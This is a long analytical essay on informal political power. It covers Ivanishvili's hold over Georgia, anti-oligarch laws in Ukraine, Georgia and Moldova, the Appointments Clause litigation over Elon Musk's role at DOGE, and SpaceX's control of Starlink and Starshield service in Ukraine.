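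By 2015 at least 38 officials had worked for companies linked to Ivanishvili, including a former driver and a former foreman who had become local governors. Any large employer in a small country may have former staff in government, so Transparency International Georgia, in *Ivanishvili's companies*, also counted officials who had come from a construction company and the Bank of Georgia, and found only two. But neither of those firms had an owner who had just been prime minister, with posts to fill. The appointments gave Ivanishvili people in government who knew him and perhaps owed him something, but they do not show that he gave those people orders.

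Ivanishvili's fortune was about $7.6 billion in 2024, equivalent to 24.8% of Georgia's output in 2023. The comparison gives some idea of what he can afford, but it does not measure his share of the economy, because a fortune builds up over many years and output is what a country produces in one. According to *What businesses and properties do GD members and officials own in Europe?* (Taktakishvili, 2025), his family also has about 20 foreign companies. Before the second round of the 2018 presidential election, his foundation promised to pay off the debts of 600,000 people. Critics called this vote-buying, and the candidate his party supported won.

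In June 2019, after large protests, Ivanishvili promised fully proportional elections. In November, members of his party who represented single-member constituencies blocked the reform. He said he was disappointed, but critics suspected that he had told them to block it. The vote is evidence of a limit on his power only if he sincerely wanted the reform, in which case his own backbenchers defeated him on an important issue. If he didn't, his public statements are a poor guide to what he wanted.

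In February 2021, five weeks after Ivanishvili gave up the party chairmanship, Prime Minister Giorgi Gakharia opposed the arrest of an opposition leader and resigned. Parliament replaced him with Garibashvili. Ivanishvili later called Gakharia's departure treason. Gakharia had been overruled, but his known disagreement was with party colleagues, and there is no public record of an order from Ivanishvili.

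Prosecutors have since charged several former members of the party's inner circle, including a defence minister, a prosecutor general and a head of the State Security Service. *Billionaire Ivanishvili turns against former proteges in Georgia* presents them as having lost his favour. Transparency International Georgia's *Pretending to fight corruption* (2025) interprets the cases as a fight between clans within the party. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Georgian Airways allegedly abducts Ivanishvili's former financial advisor*, the group has also accused Ivanishvili of using state bodies to take revenge on his former financial adviser, whom a Georgian court convicted of embezzlement and money laundering. Some of the accused may well be guilty, but if officials expect prosecution only after they fall out with Ivanishvili, even well-founded charges will give the others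 a reason to obey him.

Ivanishvili denies that he rules informally and says he only gives advice, which the government is free to ignore. When he returned as party chairman in 2018, the prime minister said Ivanishvili's role as founder "was clear to everyone", Civil.ge reported. That defence is reasonable for a party leader whose supporters know whom they are voting for. The claim that he only advises has been much harder to accept since December 2023, because party rules now let him nominate the prime minister.

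### How a small group can control a parliament

A majority of a majority can be much less than half of the whole. In a group of $n$ members, the smallest majority is

$$m(n)=\left\lfloor \frac{n}{2}\right\rfloor+1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Georgia's parliament has 150 seats, so 76 votes pass a law if every member votes. Suppose the governing party has exactly 76 seats and its members always vote together. Then 39 of them can decide how all 76 vote. If those 39 have agreed to act as a faction, 20 of them can decide for the faction:

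$$150 \rightarrow 76 \rightarrow 39 \rightarrow 20.$$

Twenty members, or 13% of parliament, can pass a law that the other 130 dislike.

This only works if the losers at each stage vote with the winners at the next. The 19 members outvoted within the faction could join the party's other 37 and win the party meeting by 56 to 20. The 37 outvoted in the party could join the 74 opposition members and defeat the law by 111 to 39. The outvoted members will vote with the winners only if defecting would hurt them more than the law does, or if they do not know that the faction exists. The arithmetic also holds only if no rival faction forms and the decision needs just a simple majority.

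A party with exactly 76 seats has no votes to spare, so a single rebel can defeat its bill. With 100 seats it could lose 24 members and still win, but control would then take 26 people, a majority of the 51 who make up a majority of the party. A narrower majority lets a smaller group control the party but makes each rebel more dangerous to that group. The members who blocked electoral reform in 2019 may have been real rebels, in which case Georgian Dream did not always vote as a bloc.

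Further nesting of majorities cannot reduce the group to one. Starting from 20, each successive majority has 11, 6, 4, 3 and then 2 members, and it stays at 2 because a majority of two people is both of them. A single controller needs something more, such as money, control of jobs or an exclusive right like Ivanishvili's right to nominate. If the 16-member council decides by simple majority, he needs eight other votes to get his candidate approved. But the other 15 members cannot nominate a candidate without changing the party's rules. They can only reject his nominee and wait for the next one.

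### Ukraine's register of oligarchs

Ukraine's 2021 anti-oligarch law counts people as oligarchs if they meet three of four criteria: taking part in politics, having significant influence over the media, controlling a monopoly business and owning very large assets.

The drafters expected people to conceal their control by using others. Richter (2023), in *Venice Commission*, explains that the media criterion covers people who control an outlet as well as those who own it on paper. It also applies to an owner who used the law's six-month grace period to transfer an outlet to someone without an "impeccable business reputation", such as a person under sanctions. Some company-law tests of control, discussed later, similarly cover more than formal ownership.

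A listed person is named in a public register, must declare assets and interests, and may not finance parties or election campaigns or take part in large privatisations. Public officials must report their contacts with him. This reporting duty falls on officials, whom the state can discipline, and it could reveal private meetings before they become a scandal. But it would probably not have exposed Choi Soon-sil, because she was not known to control a media company or a monopoly.

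The four criteria measure the means of influence. Nobody has to show that a listed person broke a law or got a decision changed, so the register could include a rich broadcaster with little political success.

The original law let the National Security and Defence Council, which the president chairs, decide whom to list as an oligarch. Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to create the register in June 2022, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Government postpones launch of oligarch register until after war*. In September 2023 the cabinet postponed the launch until three months after martial law ends and made the justice ministry responsible for it, Telishevska reported in *The Cabinet postponed the launch of the register of oligarchs*.

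Ruslan Stefanchuk, the speaker of parliament, argued that the law had made a difference even before it was implemented, according to RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Parliament Chairman Defends 'Anti-Oligarch' Law*. This may be partly true. Rinat Akhmetov, the country's richest man, gave up his media empire, so he met one fewer of the law's four criteria. But he also lost half his assets in the Russian invasion, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Venice Commission recommends Ukraine postpones anti-oligarch law*, and a Kennan Institute blog reports that the government nationalised oligarchs' shares in major industrial companies. The war and the state's other measures weakened the oligarchs without the register being opened.

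### The drafts in Georgia and Moldova

The EU made "de-oligarchisation" a condition of Georgia's progress towards membership. Many people took this to mean an end to Ivanishvili's personal control, according to International IDEA's *Georgia's eminence grise comes out of the shadows* (2023). His party, Georgian Dream, responded with a bill modelled on Ukraine's. It covered people who took part in politics, influenced broadcasters and had significant wealth. That could have described Ivanishvili, but the Anti-Corruption Bureau would decide whom to list, and his party governed the country. Public statements suggested that the authorities would apply the law to the opposition, according to InterPressNews' *Venice Commission*. The bill passed the second of three readings on 13 June 2023.

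Ziarul de Gardă reported that Moldova's draft gave parliament and the courts a part in listing people as oligarchs, and gave the accused a right to a fair hearing. In May 2023 Moldova also adopted an action plan for broader measures, including lowering from 35% to 25% the audience share at which the law treats a broadcaster as dominant.

### Listing people or changing the system

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's body of constitutional experts, reviewed all three texts. In June 2023, it adopted its opinion on Ukraine's law, *Opinion on the Law on the prevention of threats to national security*. The Commission agreed that such concentrated influence is dangerous, but advised Ukraine to defer its law and told Georgia and Moldova not to adopt theirs.

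The Commission distinguished a personal approach, which identifies individuals and restricts what they may do, from a systemic approach, which changes the conditions that let anyone gain such influence. The systemic approach uses laws on competition, media ownership, party finance, taxation, corruption and money laundering. Limits on party finance would apply to every large donor, including the AI companies that now spend on elections.

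The Venice Commission's main objection to the personal approach was that a government could use it against rivals. Under Georgia's draft law, the executive could put potential opponents on a public "blacklist" on vague grounds and without any sign of wrongdoing, according to Sakartvelos Ambebi's *The Venice Commission denounces Georgian Dream's draft law on de-oligarchization*. The Commission also worried about freedom of expression, because media ownership was one of the law's criteria. It would accept personal measures only in exceptional cases and alongside systemic reform. They would also need clear criteria, applied by an independent body, and court review.

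It called the difficulty "the great paradox of de-oligarchisation laws". A country whose courts and administration are independent enough to apply personal measures fairly also has institutions strong enough for systemic reform, which works better. If oligarchs have captured those institutions, personal measures will either fail or become a weapon for whoever controls the institutions.

The argument is convincing for Georgia, but it leaves out countries between the two extremes. In those countries, judges may be able to review a ban on one donor years before the competition authority can break up a media group. A narrow measure against a few people could then keep them from blocking the slower reform.

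Oligarchs can also capture systemic reform. *White paper on anti-oligarch reform* (2025) argues that Ukraine's oligarchs keep using their connections in the country's leadership to set up new schemes. In July 2025 parliament passed a law giving the prosecutor general more power over two anti-corruption agencies, and Zelensky signed it the same day, according to Euronews' *Kiev assiste a raro protesto contra a legislação anticorrupção* (2025). After protests, parliament restored the agencies' independence at the end of that month. *9 out of 100 possible* (2026) reports that a group of expert organisations gave Ukraine 9 points out of 100 for its work on ten priority reforms in the first three months of 2026, with none of the 10 points available for changing how the prosecutor general is chosen.

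These setbacks do not make the register look safer, because a president willing to sign the July law could also have misused a list of oligarchs drawn up by a council he chairs.

### Sanctions from abroad

Foreign sanctions also target individuals, but the people who impose them do not depend on the person they target. The United States sanctioned Ivanishvili on 27 December 2024, saying he had undermined Georgia's democratic future for Russia's benefit. The sanctions did not require him to have been convicted in court or to hold state office.

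The sanctions freeze any property Ivanishvili has under US jurisdiction and prohibit Americans from doing business with him, as JAMnews explains in *The U.S. extended sanctions against Bidzina Ivanishvili*. Foreign banks, including Georgian ones, risk losing access to the American banking system if they handle significant transactions for him. A Georgian bank may therefore refuse to serve him even though no Georgian law requires it to.

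The US sanctions on Ivanishvili rest on a national emergency declared over Russia's conduct, which the US president must renew every year. Donald Trump renewed it in 2026. A later president could let it lapse as part of a settlement with Russia, regardless of events in Georgia. Apsny.ge's *США оставили Бидзину Иванишвили в санкционном списке* (2026) reports that Ivanishvili was still on the list after the Treasury removed 125 people and organisations on 5 October 2026.

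Several EU countries have imposed sanctions of their own, but the EU as a whole has not. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a report calling for them by 436 votes to 145, according to Georgia Today's *European Parliament adopts Georgia report, calls for sanctions against Ivanishvili* (2026). The Parliament cannot impose sanctions itself, because the member governments decide. In November the EU's enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, said that most of them did not agree, Geotimes reported in *მარტა კოსის პასუხი პოლონელი ევროდეპუტატის, კშიშტოფ ბრეიზას კითხვაზე* (2026).

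Sanctions may have cost Ivanishvili money and inconvenienced him, but there is little sign that they have weakened his control of the party or moderated its conduct. In November 2025 the parliament, which the party controls, asked the Constitutional Court to ban three opposition groups. The case now also covers the only opposition party still in parliament, and new judges joined the court in September 2026, according to The Messenger's *Draft European Parliament Resolution Calls for Sanctions on Georgian Officials* (2026).

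### Plahotniuc and a lost majority

Vladimir Plahotniuc, a Moldovan businessman, also ran his country through a political party. In January 2016 Moldova's president refused to appoint him prime minister, citing doubts about his integrity. An ally, Pavel Filip, took the post instead, and Plahotniuc kept his influence.

Vladimir Plahotniuc's control of Moldova ended in June 2019, when rival parties in parliament formed a coalition government without him, and he left the country. Greek police arrested him in July 2025, and that September Greece sent him back to face charges over the theft of about $1 billion from Moldovan banks. Moldova prosecuted him under ordinary criminal law, without a register of oligarchs, but only after his opponents had won enough seats to outvote his party. If Georgia's Constitutional Court grants the bans, Ivanishvili's main rivals will not be able to compete for seats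 in parliament.

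## Elon Musk at DOGE: does the Appointments Clause reach an adviser?

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, was the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting project that President Donald Trump set up inside the White House in January 2025. Musk, a major donor to Trump's re-election campaign, worked as an adviser and left that spring. The Senate never voted on him.

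Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova drafted new laws to cover powerful people who hold no office. Musk's opponents instead relied on the Appointments Clause of the US Constitution, an existing rule for office-holders, and argued that he held an office in practice, though not formally. By March 2026, two trial judges had let that argument go forward, while a federal appeals court had thought it likely to fail on the early evidence. No court had yet held a trial on the facts.

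### DOGE and Musk's place in it

In *State of New Mexico v. Elon Musk* (2025), Judge Tanya Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described how Trump set up DOGE. On 20 January 2025 he renamed the US Digital Service, an Obama-era technology office, as the US DOGE Service. He also created a temporary organisation inside it, due to end on 4 July 2026.

The founding order was mainly about modernising software. It also required agencies to give DOGE access to their unclassified records and computer systems and to set up their own DOGE teams. By 26 February, five more orders had given DOGE a role in hiring, regulation and spending. One barred an agency from filling a vacancy if its DOGE team lead objected, unless the agency head decided otherwise, which formally left the final decision with an appointed official.

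Musk was a special government employee, a statutory category for people who do temporary work for the government, paid or unpaid, for up to 130 days in any 365-day period. The government described him as a senior adviser to the president and said he did not run DOGE. For five weeks it did not say who did. Notice & Comment's *Deposing the Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026) recounts that the government then announced that a little-known official, Amy Gleason, had been acting administrator since nearly the first day.

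### What the plaintiffs allege

Two groups sued Musk on 13 February 2025. Fourteen states, led by New Mexico, filed *New Mexico v. Musk* in Washington, D.C. Twenty-six current and former staff and contractors of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran foreign aid, filed *Does 1-26 v. Musk* in Maryland.

The states allege that Musk directed DOGE staff in at least 17 agencies. According to their complaint, the acting Treasury secretary refused to halt certain payments, DOGE staff threatened him with "legal risk", and he ended up on administrative leave. DOGE then gained full access to the system that pays out social security, tax refunds and federal wages. DOGE announced that it had cancelled 104 contracts on 31 January, 36 on 3 February, 12 on 4 February and 199 on 7 February, or 351 in eight days if no contract was counted twice.

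The complaint also alleges that Musk was responsible for an email of 28 January that invited more than 2.3 million federal workers and contractors to resign in return for pay until September. The evidence for this is indirect. Musk had sent Twitter staff a similar offer under the same title after he bought the company.

The allegations about USAID are the most detailed. On 1 February Musk called its officials to demand that they let DOGE staff into the building, and he threatened to send for federal marshals. On 3 February DOGE staff gave the agency's acting leaders a list of 58 people, mostly senior career officials, to put on leave. The next day USAID put nearly its whole workforce on leave.

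None of this is a judicial finding, because a judge who denies a motion to dismiss decides only that the plaintiffs would have a case if everything they allege were true. Musk's public statements are firmer evidence, but they are ambiguous about who was in charge. He wrote that "we spent the weekend feeding USAID into the wood chipper", which sounds as if he was. But he also said that he had asked Trump several times whether he was sure about closing the agency, and that Trump had said yes.

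### The test for an officer

The Appointments Clause requires the president to nominate "Officers of the United States" and the Senate to approve them. Congress may let the president, the courts or heads of departments appoint "inferior Officers" without Senate approval. Everyone else in government is an employee, to whom the clause does not apply.

An officer is someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under the laws of the United States. The Supreme Court considered a position's tenure, duration, pay and duties in *United States v. Germaine* (1878) to decide whether it was continuing. The position need not be permanent. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court treated an independent counsel as an officer although the post ended when its single task did. The "significant authority" requirement comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Under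 *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), it depends on how much power a person wields in carrying out assigned functions, and someone can be an officer even if others may review his decisions.

*Edmond v. United States* (1997) distinguishes inferior officers, who work under someone the Senate has confirmed, from principal officers, who answer only to the president and always need Senate confirmation. The states allege that Musk reported only to Trump. If that is true and he was an officer at all, he was a principal officer whom the Senate had not confirmed.

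### De jure or de facto authority

The Justice Department argued that Musk could not be an officer because he had no legal power to order anything. It said the Appointments Clause "turns exclusively on the de jure—not de facto—authority" a person has. Congress had created no office for Musk, so Trump had not filled one improperly. Presidents since Andrew Jackson had relied on informal advisers without asking Congress. If agency officials did what Musk wanted, the decisions were still legally theirs.

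The department had a precedent for the last point. In *Andrade v. Regnery* (1987), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld job cuts that unappointed staff had planned and largely carried out, because a properly appointed official had held final authority and taken responsibility. The clause's text also helps the government, since it refers to offices "established by Law".

Chutkan rejected the argument as circular on 27 May 2025. On the government's reading, a president needs the Senate's approval to fill a powerful office if he asks Congress to create it, but not if he creates it alone, so breaking one rule excuses him from the other. He could place a principal officer beyond the clause by calling him an adviser. She wrote that under this reading he could even authorise someone to act as a king, or let a foreign leader direct American forces, without violating the clause.

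She also rejected the claim that temporary status settles whether someone is an officer. The statute defines a special government employee as an "officer or employee", so the category can include officers. It already includes some, since the Defense Department has given this status to Senate-confirmed civilian judges. In her view, the government had applied *Andrade* backwards. The staff in that case carried out a policy for an appointed official, whereas the states allege that Musk gave orders to appointed officials, who obeyed to avoid legal action or dismissal.

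Her answer is persuasive about evasion but has weaker support in precedent. When she returned to the question in 2026, she cited an earlier opinion in which the D.C. Circuit thought it anomalous to exempt a position merely because nobody had formally created it. But that opinion concerned positions to which Congress had assigned significant authority, and the complaint against Musk is that Congress gave him none. A higher court could accept that he acted unlawfully and still hold that the Appointments Clause was the wrong rule to apply, because a separate claim covers officials who act without any legal authority.

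Even on Chutkan's reading, the clause applies to an outsider only if another person could fill the position. She found that leading DOGE qualified because Trump could put somebody else in charge. Choi Soon-sil's role would probably not qualify, because it rested on one friendship and could not have passed to a successor. A president who wanted to avoid the clause could therefore keep his adviser's role personal and informal, although a separate law on advisory committees, discussed later, covers some outside advice.

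### The Maryland injunction and its suspension

Judge Theodore Chuang, who has the Maryland case, had to weigh evidence early because the USAID workers asked for a preliminary injunction. To get one, they had to show that they would probably win and would probably suffer irreparable harm without it. He granted the injunction on 18 March 2025.

Chuang's findings about Musk were narrow. The government had shown that USAID's own officials probably made or approved the contract cancellations, suspensions and dismissals, so those acts gave the workers no case under the Appointments Clause. It produced no such evidence for the decisions to close the headquarters and take down the website. Chuang found that the workers would probably succeed in arguing that Musk had used unconstitutional power to close the headquarters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Lifts DOGE Limits in Musk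 Fight at Aid Agency* (2025). He also found that shutting down an agency created by Congress probably violated the separation of powers.

Chuang ordered the defendants to restore the workers' access to USAID's systems and to take no further steps towards closing the agency. The order also bound Jeremy Lewin, who had led the DOGE team at USAID and had since become the agency's chief operating officer. Chuang refused to exempt him, to stop people with DOGE ties from getting around the injunction. Lewin's move points to a weakness in the Appointments Clause as a check, because once an outsider's associate has a post in the agency, the government can say that the agency's own official made the decision.

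The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, paused the injunction on 25 March and three days later suspended it until the appeal was over. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum (2025), in *J. Does 1-26 v. Elon Musk*, wrote for himself and Judge Paul Niemeyer that nobody disputed Musk's involvement, but the workers had to show that he directed the two decisions without the approval of USAID's officials. Their only evidence was social media posts and news reports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and his deputy Peter Marocco were already in charge of USAID when both decisions took effect. Quattlebaum concluded that, on this record, Musk probably acted as an adviser carrying out the president's policies and met neither half of the officer test.

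Quattlebaum gave other reasons that had little to do with Musk's status. He found the workers' fears for their safety, reputations and private data too speculative to count as irreparable harm. He also noted that the workers had not sued USAID or its leaders, and that the injunction required DOGE to take corrective steps at an agency where, in Chuang's own view, DOGE had no authority to act.

The two courts differed mainly over who should lose when there is no record of approval. Chuang held the missing records against the government, which would normally have them. The Fourth Circuit held their absence against the workers, because they had to justify an injunction, which is an exceptional remedy. It added that the workers might still find proof of unconstitutional conduct as the case went on.

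The third judge, Roger Gregory, supported the stay only because the workers had sued the wrong defendants, The Hill reported. In April the workers added USAID, the State Department, Trump, Rubio and several other officials to the suit. The government, no longer bound by the injunction, then filed a *Motion to Vacate Briefing Schedule and Hold Appeal in Abeyance* (2025) to pause its appeal. The Fourth Circuit agreed on 9 June, and the appeal was still on hold in February 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Does 1-26 v. Musk*.

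### Whether Musk must testify

In August 2025 Chuang dismissed the claims for orders against Trump himself but let the rest of the Maryland case proceed. The workers now needed to find out who had decided to close the headquarters and take down the website, and when. They asked to question Musk, Marocco and Lewin under oath in pretrial depositions.

Courts require a party to show exceptional circumstances before deposing the most senior officials, a rule some judges call the apex doctrine. It protects officials' time and keeps judges from probing how the leaders of another branch reach their decisions. The government invoked the doctrine in November 2025.

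On 4 February 2026, Chuang refused to block the depositions. He doubted that the three men ranked high enough to be shielded from testifying. None had headed USAID, they had worked in informal or acting roles, and Musk had left the government, so he could not claim to be busy with official duties. The workers were asking who made the decisions, not about anyone's private reasoning. Chuang also thought they had no other way to get this information. He had ordered the government to produce documents on the key decisions and it had produced none, which he took as an admission that someone had given the orders orally.

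The Fourth Circuit overruled Chuang on 4 March by two votes to one, in the order reproduced in FindLaw's *In re*. The majority held that a party must show extraordinary circumstances to depose a high-ranking official, even on questions of plain fact. The official must have first-hand information that matters to the case and that the party cannot reasonably get elsewhere. The workers had not yet questioned some lower-ranking officials or made the agency designate a witness to speak for it. If the government's written answers were inadequate, the workers could ask Chuang to compel better ones and to punish a refusal. The majority did not rule out deposing Musk later.

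Gregory dissented, pointing out that the Fourth Circuit had once allowed the deposition of the head of a Treasury agency, who outranked these witnesses. He also noted that Musk's title seemed to describe "an entirely informal role". The workers had already questioned four USAID staff, including a former acting administrator, and received more than 2,500 pages of documents, but had not learned who gave the orders. The government had not named anyone better placed to answer.

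The government told judges that Musk had no power to order cuts, as Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight* (2026) notes, yet it also claimed that he was covered by a protection meant for powerful people. The two positions can be reconciled, because courts have extended the protection to close White House aides, including a vice president's chief of staff.

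The objection in Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, is harder to answer. Judges can usually spare officials from questioning because agencies document their decisions as they make them. Where no documents exist, the post argues, their absence is itself an extraordinary circumstance. Otherwise a person who gives orders aloud gains an advantage over one who signs them. The majority replies that ordinary methods may still reveal who decided, but this depends on someone below Musk knowing and being willing to say.

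### The states leave and the nonprofits continue

In Washington, Chutkan had refused the states an emergency order on 18 February 2025 because they lacked clear evidence of imminent, irreparable harm. In March she let them begin gathering evidence, but the D.C. Circuit paused that until she ruled on the motion to dismiss. The appeals court lifted the pause on 11 July (*In re*, 2025).

The case was then largely inactive until the states withdrew on 15 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Officials End Case Over Elon Musk's US Government Role* (2025). They gave the judge no reason, but the Arizona attorney general's office said publicly that Musk had abandoned the project and that "its mission has essentially collapsed".

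Four nonprofit groups, including the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists, continued a parallel suit. On 23 March 2026, in *State of New Mexico v. Musk* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), Chutkan let two of their four claims proceed. These allege that the Appointments Clause was violated and that DOGE acted ultra vires, meaning without any legal authority. She dismissed a separation-of-powers claim because it was in substance a claim that statutes had been violated, and another because it lumped together actions by sixteen agencies.

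Chutkan also held that she had no power to undo past grant cancellations or mass firings, because Congress has assigned those disputes to other tribunals. She could still strike down policies that continue to cause harm and forbid new ones.

Musk's departure did not end the claim against him, because the groups had sued him in his official capacity and his successor as head of DOGE automatically takes his place. This is an advantage of the office-based approach over one that targets a person. But it works only if there was a position to inherit, and the government denies that there was.

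In a related dispute, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (2026), a watchdog group, asked the Supreme Court in June 2026 to let it gather evidence on whether a White House body such as DOGE "exercises substantial independent authority". That case is separate from the two about Musk's appointment, but it involves the same factual question of who was really making decisions.

### How fast the courts moved

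| Days after 20 January 2025 | Event |
|---:|---|
| 8 | The resignation offer goes out to federal workers |
| 15 | USAID puts nearly all its staff on leave, according to the states |
| 24 | The states and the USAID workers sue |
| 57 | Chuang grants an injunction |
| 64 | The Fourth Circuit pauses it temporarily |
| 67 | The Fourth Circuit suspends it until the appeal is over |
| 127 | Chutkan refuses to dismiss the states' case |
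| 329 | The states withdraw |
| 408 | The Fourth Circuit blocks Musk's deposition for the time being |
| 427 | Chutkan lets two of the nonprofits' claims proceed |

The only order that restrained DOGE in these two cases came six weeks after USAID sent its staff home, and it was in force for seven days. If Musk worked every day from 20 January, his 130 days as a special government employee had almost run out when Chutkan first ruled that the Appointments Clause might apply to him. More than a year after the suits began, nobody had questioned him under oath.

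The delay arose partly because proving who holds informal power takes longer than proving what a named official signed. Chuang ruled within five weeks of the filing, but an agency can lose its staff, contracts and building while a case is pending. The plaintiffs also could not proceed directly against Trump, whose authority Musk was using, because both judges dismissed the claims against him. In South Korea, the legislature and the Constitutional Court dealt with Choi's influence by removing the president she advised. American courts cannot remove a president, and impeachment needs a willing Congress.

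A win on the Appointments Clause might also change less than the plaintiffs hope. Chuang found that USAID's officials had probably approved most of the disputed acts. The clause can force a properly appointed person to take responsibility for a decision, but it does much less to stop that person from approving whatever an adviser wants.

### Whose power it was

Musk said in April 2025 that he would step back from DOGE "significantly", according to Law&Crime's *Judge slams 'perverse reading' of Constitution by Trump admin fighting lawsuit challenging*. After leaving the government, he publicly fell out with Trump, which helps show whether his influence depended on Trump.

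There is no sign that Musk's hold over the agencies survived his quarrel with Trump, which suggests that he had been using the president's power rather than his own. *Court advances lawsuit against DOGE* (King, 2026) reported that the government officially disbanded DOGE after he left, but Gleason told Chutkan's court that it was still running. The Arizona office may have exaggerated the collapse, since it was explaining why it had dropped its case. Still, whatever remained of DOGE was controlled by people who had kept Trump's support.

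We can learn much less from the break about the decisions of February 2025. Trump may have wanted USAID closed and used Musk to do it, as suggested by Musk's story of asking Trump whether he was sure. Or Trump may have approved whatever Musk proposed, as the nonprofits suggest when they allege that Trump acted largely as a "rubber stamp". Either way, Musk's influence would end when he lost Trump's favour, and USAID could stay closed without him.

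A decision from those weeks on which Trump and Musk disagreed would separate the two explanations, but none is well documented. The alleged clashes are between Musk's staff and officials such as the acting Treasury secretary, who refused them and lost his post. If a court finds those accounts true, Musk had decisive influence over officials through authority borrowed from Trump, much as Choi had through Park. His satellite network, on which armies depend, did not come from Trump, and he kept control of it after they fell out.

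## Starlink: a private network that armies depend on

Elon Musk runs SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the satellite internet service Starlink. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has relied on Starlink to talk to its troops, supply them and fly drones, and the US military relies on it too. Musk's influence at DOGE came from the president, but he has influence through Starlink because he runs the supplier, and an army with no comparable alternative has to accept SpaceX's decisions about where the service works.

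### How the operator controls the service

A Starlink user's terminal is a small dish that exchanges radio signals with whichever satellite is passing overhead. The satellite connects the user to the internet through a ground station, sometimes by way of other satellites. Each satellite flies so low that it stays in view for only a few minutes, so the network has to track where every active terminal is and hand it on to the next satellite. SpaceX can therefore refuse service to a terminal based on its account, location or speed. Blocking an account shuts off a stolen terminal without affecting others nearby. Blocking by location, called geofencing, cuts off service across a whole area. A speed limit can disconnect fast drones while leaving a field hospital online.

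Starlink had roughly 11,000 satellites in November 2026, according to *Iran Used Elon Musk’s Starlink to Attack US Forces* (Paoletto, 2026). *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (Air Force Times) reported that more than a dozen US drone systems were using terminals for Starshield, SpaceX's military version of the service, when the United States began bombing Iran in February 2026.

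### Crimea in 2022

In September 2023 The Washington Post printed an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast, which thwarted a Ukrainian sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that the area had never been active, so SpaceX had not deactivated anything, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*.

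Isaacson then corrected himself twice. He first said that the Ukrainians had mistakenly thought coverage reached Crimea, and that they had asked Musk to enable it. He later added that Musk had set the policy earlier and only reaffirmed it on the night of the attack, KTVZ reported. According to the Post's correction, which The Daily Wire reproduced, Musk had "already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack began. That still differs from Musk's claim that coverage there had never been active.

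Musk himself said he had turned down an emergency request to activate the service in Crimea, because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The correction matters a good deal for judging his conduct, since declining to extend a service is different from cutting it off in the middle of an attack, but it matters less for the question of who decided whether the service would be available.

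### Kherson in 2022

A more serious allegation is that Musk ordered a Starlink shutdown in late September 2022, when Ukraine was trying to retake territory around the southern city of Kherson. Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported in July 2025 that he had told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson (reprinted in Daily Asian Age, *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory*, 2025). SpaceX staff deactivated more than 100 terminals, and large parts of the front went dark on the company's internal maps, according to 2LT (2025). SpaceX disputed the report as inaccurate (Particle.news, *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*).

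Ukrainian military officials and advisers confirmed that service failed near the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*, but the claim that Musk ordered the shutdown rests on the three unnamed people. An unnamed Ukrainian official said that the outage stopped troops from encircling the Russians at Beryslav, a town east of Kherson. Euromaidan Press calls this the first "documented" case of Musk cutting coverage over an active battlefield, but "documented" is too strong, because SpaceX disputes the order and only anonymous sources describe it.

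### Contracts and registered terminals

The US government now buys Starshield for Ukraine under a contract whose terms are largely classified, according to UA.News' *US Congressman Himes may not support SpaceX funding* (2026). Starshield has extra security features but uses the same commercial satellites as Starlink. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Musk that sharing those satellites did not entitle SpaceX to make "unilateral changes to the service" (Himes (2026)). The contract may give the government a legal claim if SpaceX changes the service, but SpaceX's engineers still run the satellites.

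Russian troops were also using Starlink, through terminals smuggled to the front. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals in Ukraine at Kyiv's request, and Ukraine regained ground afterwards, according to Freedom Bunker's *Musk Enraged As Iran Reportedly Used Starlink To Steer Drone Attacks* (2026). Ordinary terminals in Ukraine have since had a speed limit of 70–90 km/h. In Sega's *Мъск най-после призна, че той е ограничил Starlink за Украйна* (2026), Serhii Sternenko, who advised a former defence minister, said that any terminal meant to work on the move needed a separate registration and had to join Starshield. If so, the system that kept Russian troops off the network also put all of Ukraine's satellite-guided drones on one service, where a single limit could affect them all.

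### Who slowed Starshield in October 2026?

On the night of 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine stopped working above about 160 km/h. Ukraine's forces had no warning, and the limit disrupted several missions, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine could no longer shoot down jet-powered Russian drones. Normal speeds returned on 24 October.

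Nobody has publicly admitted ordering the limit on Ukraine's Starshield access. Musk wrote that the US government controls Starshield and that the military "and ultimately POTUS" decide any limits on it. Trump said "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon", according to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?*. The White House called the limit a technical malfunction, according to Pitsuriak's *Musk said that Ukraine allegedly violated the terms of use of “Starlink* (2026). Anonymous officials also disagree. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. Another US official said that "Elon did it unilaterally", according to CNN's reporting in Hindustan Times' *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block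 SpaceX's federal funding* (2026).

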